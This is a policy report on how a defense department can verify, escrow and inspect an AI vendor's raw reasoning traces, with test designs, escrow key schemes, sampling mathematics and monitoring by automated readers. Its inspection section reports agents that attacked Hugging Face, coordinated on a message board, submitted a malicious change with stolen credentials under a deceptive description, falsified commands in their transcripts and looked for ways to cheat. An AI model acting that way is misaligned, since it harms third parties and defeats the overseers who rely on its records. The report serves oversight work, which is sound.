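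The bill usually gives one total for output, so the tester has to add up the tokens in the trace, the full progress notes and the answer before comparing. A match doesn't prove that the text is genuine, since a tidied-up version could be the same length. If a vendor returns the full trace in encrypted form, the department can keep the encrypted copies from the 200 test requests. After delivery, it picks 20 and has the vendor decrypt them in front of an evaluator. Each should match the delivered record character for character. A dishonest vendor could stage the decryption, but the check would reveal an undeclared filter or a faulty export. On a disconnected network, an administrator could save the model's output where the serving software produces it and compare it directly with the delivered record.

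The test for (f) is the weakest because it can show that the store blocks bulk copying, but not that nobody has trained a model on a trace by other means.

Several of these tests need an automated connection to the model. An official told Vincent in September that "there's no API access to GenAI.mil", the department's unclassified AI platform. An office using it would have to type in 200 requests by hand, and probably wouldn't receive token counts or encrypted copies to compare. It also can't log traffic with its own software, so the platform's operator would have to supply the records. A defense office could borrow language from GSA's March draft, which requires the contractor to provide tools and interfaces that let the government run its own benchmarks automatically on the production system, without having to reveal the questions.

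### Marking traces that repeat classified inputs

A trace that repeats classified inputs must carry their classification marking, which may be higher than the answer's. The answer "Evasion is likely" might be safe to share with a port authority even if the trace quotes an intercepted radio call that is not. A trace can also combine facts that are harmless separately but reveal something secret together.

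The safe default is to give each trace the highest marking of anything in the model's input, including system instructions and retrieved documents, and to raise it when the combination is more sensitive than any single input. This will mark some traces too high, which keeps out reviewers who could otherwise have read them. The trace may also need a label for the vendor's proprietary information.

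The government's software attaches a marking to each request and document, and the vendor only has to copy the highest marking into the record. A government official reviews a trace only when someone wants to raise its marking or release it to readers with a lower clearance. This arrangement answers a vendor's likely objections that its staff have no authority to classify government information and that it doesn't want to be liable for a wrong label.

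Those reviews could create a backlog. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon is starting to use AI for classification work. Reviewing traces would be an obvious use for such a tool. It would need careful testing, because its errors would either release a secret or hide evidence from an evaluator.

### The size of the archive

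Storage is a fairly small problem. The War Department counted 1.3 million GenAI.mil users and "tens of millions" of prompts in the platform's first five months. If the total was 50 million prompts, the annual rate would be 120 million. At 3,000 tokens per trace and about four bytes per token, a year of traces would take up about 1.4 terabytes before backups, which fits on an ordinary disk. Users have also deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which can generate far more text than people asking questions. A hundredfold increase would bring the total to about 144 terabytes, which is still manageable.

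The vendor will object that the archive is small enough to steal. Someone could leave with a year of its model's reasoning traces in a pocket, and the amount at risk would grow every month.

The department can accept fewer traces because it could never read them all. A trace of 3,000 tokens is roughly 2,250 words, or about ten minutes' reading. A reviewer who reads 40 a day will read about 10,000 a year, so even a 1 percent sample of 120 million traces would occupy 120 reviewers for a year. A narrower term would set the sample by what reviewers and monitors can handle, perhaps 5,000 traces a month, with a 12-month right of recall and deletion on a fixed date. The unsampled traces could stay in encrypted storage on the network where the model generated them, so that neither side builds up a readable archive.

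### Support contractors that build models

The vendor's worry about competing contractors also applies to several of the department's own AI suppliers. The eight companies in the classified-network agreements are SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Four of them run large cloud businesses, and three of those four belong to companies that develop their own models, so a trace from OpenAI's model could be stored by a competitor.

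Traditional defense contractors are also starting to work on models. In a press release, Palantir (2026) announced that the defense manufacturer L3Harris was fine-tuning open models on its own data, and that the two companies would explore building AI models for use in the field. An engineer at either company might support a military program and train a model on the same day.

A vendor will object that a ban on competitors is hard to apply when it isn't clear who the competitors are. It may ask the department to exclude every company that trains models, which could leave the department without the people who run its systems. Restricting individuals is more practical. Each reader discloses their employer, signs a confidentiality agreement and agrees not to work on training text-generating models for, say, 12 months after last reading a trace. The department also encrypts the stored traces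 with a key that only it holds, so the company that owns the disks can't read them. If the vendor objects to a reader, it has five working days to give a reason, and the contracting officer decides.

### Open-weight models as the alternative

A department that runs an open-weight model can log every token, keep the logs as long as it likes, and run the editing and resampling tests that a delivery clause does not make possible.

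Two of the eight suppliers, NVIDIA and Reflection, were included to provide open models. Undersecretary Emil Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that NVIDIA's agreement centers on its Nemotron models and that Reflection had not released a model when it joined. The announcements gave no dates for any model's availability on classified networks, and some companies were still settling contract details.

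Reflection published the weights of its first model, Beam, on 16 October 2026, five and a half months after the agreements. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a package with several compressed versions of the model, settings for common serving software, fine-tuning code, and tools to measure how fine-tuning changes the model's abilities and safeguards. Beam has 501 billion parameters and a permissive Apache 2.0 license, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch.

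The model's size determines much of the cost. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone need about one terabyte of memory, so the classified network would need a cluster of expensive accelerators. Compressing the weights to four bits per parameter would cut the memory to about a quarter of that but lower quality somewhat. An evaluator should treat each compressed version as a separate model, since a disclosure rate measured on the full weights may not hold for the compressed ones.

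Capability is the usual reason to stay with a closed vendor. According to Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, Beam scored about as well in Reflection AI's own tests as GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from July that had a successor by August. Forlini adds that open models trail proprietary ones in many cases. The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*, also using the company's results, places Beam ahead of other American open models and slightly behind the best Chinese ones.

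Fine-tuning might close the gap for narrow tasks. In Palantir's press release, an L3Harris executive claims that L3Harris's own models beat the leading laboratories' within a few days in the company's test environment and cut costs by 95 percent. The release doesn't describe the tests, and all the companies involved have an interest in the result. But the Daily Upside cites a study of 6,800 tasks in which cheaper models cost more than expensive ones on a third of the tasks, because they took longer and sometimes failed.

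A defense buyer has fewer open models to choose from than a private company. The Defense Department avoids capable Chinese models because of security risks, according to an Axios story relayed by El Balad's *نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي أمريكي مفتوح الأوزان يقتحم السباق*. GSA's March draft would have allowed only AI systems developed and produced in the United States and banned components developed by foreign entities. That wording could exclude an American company's adaptation of a Chinese model. VentureBeat reports that Cursor and NVIDIA have both released such adaptations. American options include Nemotron, Beam, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab, open models from Google and Meta, and Trinity-Large-Thinking, a 399-billion-parameter reasoning model from the San Francisco company Arcee.

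The department, or a contractor it pays, has to install updates, repair the serving software, test each new version and replace the model when it becomes outdated. If the department fine-tunes the model, it also has to make sure that this training doesn't reward or penalize the trace, which it would otherwise ask the vendor about. It still has to ask the developer about the original training. Beam's published code shows customers how to train the model further, but they still need the developer to say whether graders saw its traces.

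An open model also doesn't guarantee access to raw traces if another company runs it. Palantir uses Nemotron in a product for US agencies, according to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*. An agency that buys such a product would still need a contract clause requiring delivery of the traces, although the integrator could no longer refuse on the grounds that the model's developer won't release them.

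The department can compare the two kinds of model by running both on its 200 past transponder gaps. If the closed model gets 180 right and the open one 150, an office that needs correct answers quickly may do better with the closed model, even without traces. If the scores are 180 and 175, the open model is a realistic alternative to a vendor that refuses to deliver traces, and the department can use that in negotiations.

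## Holding raw traces in escrow

A vendor that refuses to let readable traces accumulate on a government network might accept an archive that the government stores but can't open by itself. Software buyers already use escrow similarly, to obtain a supplier's source code if the supplier fails them.

### Ordinary software escrow

A software company normally delivers object code, which a computer can run but people can't read, and keeps the source code needed to repair it. DoD ESI's *Commercial Software Licensing* (2013), training material from a Defense Department office for software purchasing, describes the usual compromise. A neutral company, the escrow agent, holds the source code and releases it to the customer only after an agreed event. Its examples include the publisher going out of business, a bankruptcy petition, a change of control and a material breach of contract. The customer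 may then use the code to keep its own system running.

Kilpatrick Townsend's *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements* says the deposit should contain everything a reasonably technical person needs to run, maintain and modify the software. The model clause in *Guidance on Source Code Escrow and Escrow Agreements* (2025), from Virginia's state technology agency, VITA, requires the escrow agent to test each deposit within 30 days. The agent compiles the source code and compares the result with the program the customer runs. If the files are encrypted, the agent must also confirm that it has the keys.

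Defense procurement rules also allow escrow. The DFARS section *227.7203-2 Acquisition of other than commercial computer software* lists data escrow agreements among the alternatives to delivering source code. The Department of Defense's companion guidance, *PGI 227.7203-2 Acquisition of other than commercial computer software*, requires the contract to include the escrow agreement and the government's license rights in the deposit. The department's *DoD IP Guidebook* (2025) adds that release can depend on a date, such as ten years after the deposit, as well as on an event.

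The DFARS passages concern noncommercial software, and Virginia's guidance excludes off-the-shelf packages. A department therefore can't cite them to claim a right to escrow of a commercial model's traces, though it and the vendor can agree to a similar arrangement.

Voting machines provide a closer precedent, because states want to examine the software while its vendor is still in business. The California Elections Code requires the agency that tested the approved source code to send an exact copy directly to escrow, so the vendor has no chance to substitute another version. Under the California Code of Regulations, a court can order a review of the deposit during an investigation. The order must name the people who may read the material and those responsible for preventing tampering. A rule filed with the North Carolina Office of Administrative Hearings lets agents of the state elections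 board, a purchasing county or a political party examine escrowed material on request, without having to show that the vendor has failed.

### How traces differ from source code

Source code changes only occasionally, and the California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations* requires vendors to deposit the code of election management systems once a year or after each major release. The ship tool, by contrast, would produce 3.65 million traces a year at 10,000 cases a day. In 2013 DoD ESI listed a price of $1,700 per deposit, so depositing each trace separately would cost about $6.2 billion a year. No agent would charge that much, but the figure shows that there would be too many deposits for people to handle individually, so software has to do it.

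A trace also contains the customer's data. An escrow agent for ordinary source code holds only the vendor's secrets, and Virginia lets the vendor hire the agent. The custodian of a ship trace could have access to intelligence reports, so it would need the right clearances. Both the vendor and the customer should have to approve the custodian, because the investigation may be about the vendor's own product.

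Escrowed traces differ most from escrowed source code after the vendor retires the model. Reviewers can still read an old trace, but to find out whether the phrase "suspected smuggler" swayed the answer, they may need to repeat the question with and without it. They can't do that on a model that no longer runs, and its successor may behave differently. Old source code remains more useful because a programmer can still compile it if the deposit includes the necessary tools.

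An escrow agent can also confirm that deposited source code is genuine by compiling it. Traces have no equivalent test, because each run of a model produces a different trace.

### A design for trace escrow

No trace escrow is known to be in use, so the following design is a proposal. It starts from the encrypted trace that several vendors' interfaces already return and that customers can store. It would add a decryption key, or a decryption service, outside the vendor's sole control.

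Storing the existing encrypted copies is not enough, because they never yield readable text and the vendor restricts where they work. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, accounts within one parent organization are linked automatically. An outside custodian's account would not be linked, so for models with an account restriction, the API would drop the reasoning without an error message. A stored copy may also still exist after every model that Anthropic allows to read it is no longer available.

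The vendor would therefore add a separate escrow copy:

1. The custodian creates a pair of keys for the contract. Anyone with the public key can lock a record, but only the private key can unlock it. The custodian keeps the private key inside a tamper-resistant device and gives the vendor the public key.
2. When the model finishes a trace, the vendor's server encrypts the complete text with a new random key. It then locks that small key with the contract's public key and returns the result with the answer.
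3. The department's software stores this escrow copy with the question, the retrieved documents, the summary, the answer and the version labels.
4. The software computes a *cryptographic hash* of the whole record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. It sends the hash to the custodian, who notes the time.
5. When a release condition occurs, the department sends the custodian the records it wants opened. The custodian checks them against the stored hashes, decrypts them and gives the readable text to approved reviewers.

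The department holds the encrypted records and the custodian holds the key, so neither can read the records alone. The model continues to use the vendor's ordinary encrypted trace, so conversations work as before. On a classified network, cleared staff would have to run the custodian's device inside the network.

Each contract needs its own keys. If a vendor used one key for all its customers, a custodian or thief who had it could open any customer's traces, which, as Anthropic notes, can contain private information. No sensible vendor would hand over such a key, and a department shouldn't want the liability of holding it. With a new pair of keys each month, a stolen key would open about 300,000 of the ship tool's traces instead of a full year's.

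The escrow copy should also be in a format that the model's API doesn't accept. Anthropic added its checks on earlier messages because users could edit a conversation and get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Someone who stole a government archive might try the same thing if the API accepted its contents.

A vendor that doesn't want to change its encryption could instead install its own decryption software in a sealed device at the custodian's site. The closest commercial precedent may be Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template*, a cloud software agreement that covers access credentials as well as source code. But a decryption service would still depend on the vendor, which could break it with a faulty update or drop support for old records. If the software used a key shared with other customers, the custodian would also need strict limits on what it could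 submit for decryption. A contract key is the better choice if the vendor will agree to one.

### A boarding disputed six months later

Suppose the navy boards the ship because of the model's answer and finds nothing. Six months later, the ship's owner files a claim for damages. Under the contract, a formal claim about an action that relied on the model is a release condition. The department sends the custodian the claim and the stored record. The vendor has five working days to object and does not. The hash matches the one from the day of the answer, and the custodian decrypts the trace.

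The reviewers find the conflict between the two ownership databases, one of which names a sanctioned firm. On page seven, they also find the receiving-station outage that made the model drop its tanker theory. The outage could have explained the whole gap in the position reports, but the model still concluded that evasion was likely, relying mainly on the disputed ownership record.

According to the summary, the model had checked the ownership records and weighed the two explanations. The summary omitted the conflict and the outage, and the answer gave no warning either. The reviewers can now separate the model's error of giving too much weight to a contested record from the summarizer's omissions. The department's search log also shows that the tool had retrieved both ownership records, so displaying the search results might have alerted the analyst before the boarding.

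The trace doesn't mention the phrase "suspected smuggler", so the reviewers also repeat the question with and without it to measure its effect.

The investigation depends on things that several parties had to keep from the start:

| What must survive | Who keeps it | What reviewers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow copy of the trace, including reasoning between searches | Department | The reasoning itself |
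| Question, system instructions and retrieved documents | Department | Any way to tell whether the model misread a source or invented a fact |
| Summary and answer as the analyst saw them | Department | The comparison with the trace |
| Model version, reasoning setting and summarizer version | Department | The means to repeat the test on the right product |
| Hash and time of deposit | Custodian | Evidence that nobody changed the record later |
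| Private key and decryption software | Custodian | All readable text |
| The model in working order | Vendor | Repeated runs with changed questions |

Integrators can break this chain by accident. Anthropic's compaction feature saves space by replacing older parts of a long conversation with a summary. An integrator that stored only the compacted conversation would lose some of the text the model had used, so the department should save each record before compaction. Reviewers also have nothing to compare with the trace if the tool never requested a summary of the reasoning. A summary made later would be evidence only about the later summarizer.

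Keeping the model running will cost the vendor more than keeping a key. Depositing the weights with the custodian would solve the problem in principle, but vendors guard weights even more closely than traces. A department could ask the vendor to keep each version available while its traces remain in escrow, or at least to give enough notice before retiring it to allow any outstanding tests.

### What a hash can't prove

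The matching hash shows that the record hasn't changed since the department deposited it six months earlier, but not that it was complete or genuine then. If the vendor's server had removed page seven before encrypting the trace, the department would have computed a valid hash of an incomplete record, and every later check would have succeeded.

A department has several partial remedies. The custodian's device could decrypt each trace and report only its token count, so the department could check the length against the bill without anyone reading the text. As with delivered traces, a matching length would not prove that the text is genuine. Where the government or an integrator runs the model on its own network, an administrator could copy the output directly from the serving software into escrow. The vendor then could not edit it after generation, much as California's vendors cannot edit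 code on its way from the testing agency.

The vendor could also certify that its deposits are complete. The California Code of Regulations' *Vendor Certification of Deposit* requires voting-system vendors to do this within five working days of a submission. A certificate gives the department a clearer claim against the vendor if the deposit turns out to be incomplete, though it doesn't prove anything about the text.

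People would still have to read some traces, and defense programs have struggled with this kind of checking. Every program the Government Accountability Office selected considered a full review of data deliverables slow and resource-intensive, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*. Software should therefore check the length, labels and hash of every record, and people should read only a sample.

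The department itself might have a reason to tamper with the records. For example, someone might delete a trace that showed an analyst ignoring an obvious warning. The custodian's hash would show that the record had existed, but not what it contained. If each new hash also incorporates the previous one, nobody can remove an entry from the middle of the list without leaving a visible break. A backup of the encrypted records at another site would protect the contents.

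### Expired keys, deletion and disputed releases

Organizations replace encryption keys regularly, and someone may destroy an old key because it is no longer in use. Every trace encrypted with it would then become unreadable. If the retention period is 12 months, the custodian has to keep the private key for March 2027 until the end of March 2028. It should also decrypt a few old records with the backup key each quarter, because an untested backup may not work.

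Destroying a key can be a useful way to delete traces, since it makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. But it deletes a month's records at once, so the custodian must first re-encrypt any record that is part of an open investigation with a new key. Reviewers' decrypted copies need their own deletion date, because destroying the key doesn't affect them.

Ordinary escrow's release conditions would work badly for traces. In DoD ESI's sample clause, the customer gets the source code only after terminating the contract for cause. A department that copied this wording would have to give up the model to read one trace. "Material breach" is also a poor condition, because the two sides could argue for months about whether a breach occurred, and the trace might be the evidence needed to settle it.

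Release conditions are better if the custodian can verify them from a document, such as a court order, a formal claim or a signed notice from an inspector general. If a request covers no more than, say, 50 traces, the custodian should release them after five working days unless an agreed arbitrator blocks the release. Larger requests could wait for the arbitrator's decision. A mistaken release can't be undone, but 50 traces expose little of the vendor's method, and the model could be retired before a long delay ends. The custodian must suspend deletion as soon as it receives a request, even if the vendor objects.

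Custodians will also attract attackers, especially if one company holds keys for several vendors. The custodian shouldn't store the archive as well, so that a thief who steals only the keys has nothing to decrypt. In case its device fails or it goes out of business, the custodian can split a backup of each private key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild the key. The department, the vendor and the custodian would each hold one share, so the department and the vendor could recover the key together but not alone. The vendor should receive the log of every decryption, because otherwise a dishonest custodian and a department official could open the archive without the vendor knowing.

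### Scheduled releases for acceptance testing

Escrow works well for investigations, which concern a few records and usually begin with a documented event. If the custodian can release traces only after an incident, escrow doesn't help with acceptance testing, because the evaluator needs to read the traces before the department relies on the model.

A contract can solve this by scheduling releases. The Department of Defense's guidance on time-based escrow is a precedent. For example, the department could send 200 test requests each time the vendor introduces a new model version, and the custodian could open those traces within two days. Tying releases to versions is better than tying them to calendar dates, because a quarterly release might come long after a new model has gone into use under the department's 30-day target.

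With six new versions a year, scheduled releases would give the government readable text for 1,200 of the 3.65 million traces the ship tool produces. The vendor may still object that this amounts to delivering the traces. Each release would also test the keys. If the vendor allows releases only after incidents, the department has to accept each new version based on its answers and summaries, and may first find out that the escrow doesn't work when it needs a trace for an investigation.

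## Inspection of raw traces by cleared reviewers

A vendor that rejects both delivery and escrow may still let reviewers read selected traces on equipment it controls and take away only their findings. OpenAI has let outside researchers read raw traces on its premises, and the terms of that access are a useful starting point for a defense contract.

### Outside readers so far

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed to let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. The researchers reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, all with raw chains of thought.

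OpenAI kept considerable control over the review. It and the researchers agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates to examine. The researchers could request data but couldn't retrieve it themselves. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. Citing intellectual property, it also limited the published report to thirty verbatim passages from the traces. The researchers' private report to OpenAI had quoted more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others.

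For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, it supplied a larger, overlapping set of 1,196, found with a simple search for agents that had visited the message board used to organize the attack. To test whether this set was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This check works because the board was a separate record from the transcripts. A department could use its own log of requests in the same way.

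Some of the raw transcripts contained false entries because the agents had found a way to make one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. About 7 percent of the transcripts showed signs of this, always in small and obvious tests. The agents did not seem to try to change the record of their reasoning.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a more permanent arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outside teams with ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a great idea and promised that "we will do the same" (quoted in Prothom Alo, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*).

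Anthropic began giving outside evaluators employee-level access in October, starting with six METR employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions in a few categories, such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds that METR can publicly object to redactions it considers excessive, and that binding agreements wall the team off from its METR colleagues. Other evaluators have less access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system in which those at the lowest level,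 such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced a narrower program on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and that OpenAI selects which staff Apollo may speak to. A researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.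 Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the program but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

METR's part of the program comes closest to trace inspection. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with access to *rollouts*, the records of a model's complete attempts at tasks, which would normally include its reasoning. METR can also run experiments on saved versions of the model.

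METR's October 2025 review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic drew its nonpublic evidence from internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. The UK's AISI, a government institute, seems to have had raw traces from GPT-6 Astra, since its finding that the model recognized automated replies depended on them. No public account of the terms of its access is known.

| Reviewer | Raw traces | Experiments on the model |
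|---|---|---|
| METR, evaluation of GPT-5, 2025 | Yes, with automated review | Yes |
| METR, review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, 2025 | None mentioned | Earlier METR tests of Claude models |
| AISI, tests of GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Apparently yes | Yes, simulated exercises |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Yes, about 1,300 transcripts | Not on the main model involved |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Likely, but not stated | Likely, but not stated |
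| METR at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Probably, in rollouts | Yes, on one training run |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Not stated, though it will assess whether reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Yes |
| Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Not stated | Transluce on approved models; Goodfire studies model internals |

A defense department that asked to inspect traces from its own use of a model would be asking for something new, because none of these reviewers did that as a customer. But it would be asking for much less than an embedded evaluator gets, because it needs only those traces and doesn't need to see the vendor's training.

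### Terms for a defense inspection

The department should choose the cases from its own request log, because a list from the vendor could omit requests without anyone noticing. It should choose them only after the vendor can no longer change the traces or their summaries. Otherwise the vendor could run a more careful summarizer on the chosen requests, or tidy their traces before anyone reads them. This could happen without bad faith, because an engineer who knows which 299 requests an auditor will read will naturally check those first.

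Reviewers can use hashes, as in escrow, to detect whether a trace was changed before inspection. The vendor's software sends the department a hash of each trace along with the answer, and the department saves the hash and the summary. Weeks later, the department draws request numbers at random, and the vendor opens those traces for the reviewers to check against the saved hashes.

Where reviewers read the traces depends on where the model runs. If it runs in the vendor's commercial cloud, they could use a terminal in the vendor's office, with no printer or outside connection. If it runs on a classified network, the reading room would be on government premises. The vendor would still control access to the traces through its software, and any representative it sends would need a clearance.

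Reviewers should be able to take out counts, request numbers and a reason for each judgment. The vendor will worry mostly about verbatim quotation. OpenAI's limit of thirty passages applied to a public report, whereas the reviewers' report to the department would be classified. The contract could allow unlimited quotation in working notes that stay in the room, and perhaps thirty short passages in the report they take out. A government official still has to mark the notes with their classification, since they may repeat classified questions.

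Each reviewer and the reviewer's employer must sign confidentiality agreements with the vendor. The employer also agrees to keep its reviewers apart from colleagues who build models or advise the vendor's competitors. The agreements must not stop anyone from reporting suspected wrongdoing to an inspector general.

Most disputes will probably concern what may leave the room. The vendor may say that a passage reveals its methods, while the reviewers say that their finding makes no sense without it. The contract could name a cleared arbiter whom both sides accept, since a contracting officer works for one of the parties and may lack the technical background to decide. The arbiter would read the passage in the room and rule within five working days. Until then, the disputed note would stay in the room, and the undisputed findings would go to the department.

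Two of Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are worth copying. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. A third term is less suitable because it bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In a defense inspection, it would be enough for the vendor to confirm or deny an employee's statement in writing and for the report to record any refusal.

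### Choosing the reviewers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks evaluators to have expertise in assessing frontier models and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Defense reviewers also need clearances, and few people meet all these conditions.

| Reviewers | Independence | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | Independent of the vendor, but perhaps not of the program that wants the model in use | Know the mission and the records; may have little experience with traces |
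| Independent contractors | Depends on their other clients and on who controls their future access | Often strong on models, weaker on the mission |
| Vendor's cleared staff | Weakest, since they would be judging their employer's product | Know the model and summarizer best |

Government evaluators should come from outside the program office, because an office under pressure to field a new model within 30 days has reason to want the evaluation to find no problems.

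Declining payment doesn't make outside experts fully independent. Wijk and colleagues took no fee from OpenAI, although they used about $400,000 in free API credits. They acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting future investigators affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A department can reduce this pressure by paying the contractor itself and writing the right of inspection into the purchase contract, so that the vendor can't withdraw it after a critical report. Legislation could go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one element of an AI safety law.

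The vendor's staff can still help during an inspection by explaining an odd abbreviation in a trace or a gap in a log, but they shouldn't decide whether a summary is misleading. Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had built the datasets. Some vendor engineers already work inside classified organizations; the Council on Foreign Relations mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen with the NSA.

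A sensible team would have a government lead who draws the sample and signs the findings, two or three contractors who read the traces, and a vendor engineer who answers questions. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. A defense inspection is a smaller job, though, and its size depends mainly on how many traces the team must read.

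### How many traces to read

Before reading anything, the two sides should define a serious mismatch between a summary and its trace. For the ship tool, it could be a summary that contradicts the trace, omits a conflict in the evidence behind the conclusion, or states a possibility as a fact.

If a share *p* of all traces have such a mismatch with their summaries, the chance that *n* randomly chosen traces include none is

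(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 percent and *n* at 299, this is just under 5 percent. So if reviewers read 299 traces and find no serious mismatch, the department can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. If they read only 59 and find none, it can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 5 percent.

This assumes that reviewers notice every mismatch. If they notice only 80 percent, the 299 clean traces put a 1 percent limit on the mismatches they *would have noticed*, which is 0.8*p*. The limit on *p* is then 1.25 percent. To get back to 1 percent, they have to read more:

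| Limit on the mismatch rate, 95 percent confidence | Clean traces needed if reviewers notice every mismatch | If they notice 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

The department can measure how much its reviewers miss by having someone outside the team alter 50 summaries so that they no longer match their traces, then mix them in with the rest. If the reviewers catch 40, their measured detection rate is 80 percent. But with only 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68 percent. In that case, the limit calculated from 299 clean traces would rise to about 1.5 percent.

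A single real mismatch among 299 traces raises the upper limit on the mismatch rate to about 1.6 percent, even if the reviewers make no errors. The contract should state in advance what the team does after finding a mismatch, because otherwise one side will want to stop when the result looks good and the other will want to keep reading. For example, the team could read 473 traces in total, which would still support a 1 percent limit if it found only one mismatch.

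The limit also applies only to the kind of traces in the sample. If 2 percent of the ship tool's requests concern boardings, a random sample of 299 will include about six of them, too few to say much about boardings. A department that cares mainly about boardings should draw all 299 from those requests.

Random samples are weakest at detecting rare, deliberate misconduct. If the model knowingly invents a source in one of every 100,000 traces, it will invent about 36 sources a year at 3.65 million traces a year, and any of them could lead to a wrongful boarding. A random sample of 299 traces has about a 0.3 percent chance of including one. For a 95 percent chance, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 traces, which would take one person roughly 30 years at 40 traces a day.

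Deliberate misconduct may also cluster in particular situations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face usually began looking for ways to cheat after OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. The ship tool's model might face a similar situation if it received a request while the ownership database was offline and had no honest way to complete the check. The department should add a second, targeted list of such requests, along with complaints, unusually short traces, and cases where the search log doesn't match the summary. According to The Decoder, METR has urged AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehavior systematically, and such a log would help the department select cases. The reviewers must leave the targeted cases out of the rate calculation, because the department chose them for looking suspicious.

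### Automated readers

For long agent runs, people can't read even a modest sample. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens. At ten minutes per 3,000 tokens, a person would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, to read one transcript of three million tokens. Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and say they couldn't have finished the investigation in time otherwise.

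These automated readers made serious mistakes. One missed a large part of the data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the automated reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A search for falsified commands found 96 transcripts but missed others, including that of the agent that had started the message board.

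GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and made up about 5 percent of the agents involved. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed any. A defense team should use a reader from a different developer, preferably an open-weight model run by the government and installed where the traces are stored, so that no text leaves. The team should require the reader to give the exact location of every problem it reports, so that a person can go straight to the passage.

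Reviewers then have to check both the traces the reader flags and those it passes. Suppose it reads 100,000 traces and flags 2,000. Reviewers check 200 of the flagged traces at random and confirm problems in 120, which suggests about 1,200 real problems among all the flagged traces. They also read 299 unflagged traces and find nothing. This only limits the problem rate among the 98,000 unflagged traces to 1 percent, so the reader could have missed up to about 980 problems and caught as few as 55 percent of the total. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged traces and again find nothing, that minimum rises to about 92 percent.

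The vendor may also offer results from its own monitors. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company plans more chain-of-thought monitoring. The monitors' flags would be useful for the targeted list, but the team should test them in the same way before relying on them.

### From reading to experiments

Inspection works well for checking the fidelity of summaries, because reviewers can compare each summary with the raw trace. They can measure how often the summarizer drops or invents a disclosure and see what kind of content it tends to omit. If most omissions are conflicts between sources, the department can tell its analysts to check the sources themselves.

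Reviewers learn much less about a trace's faithfulness from reading it. They can check some statements against the search log, but they can't see an influence that the model never wrote down.

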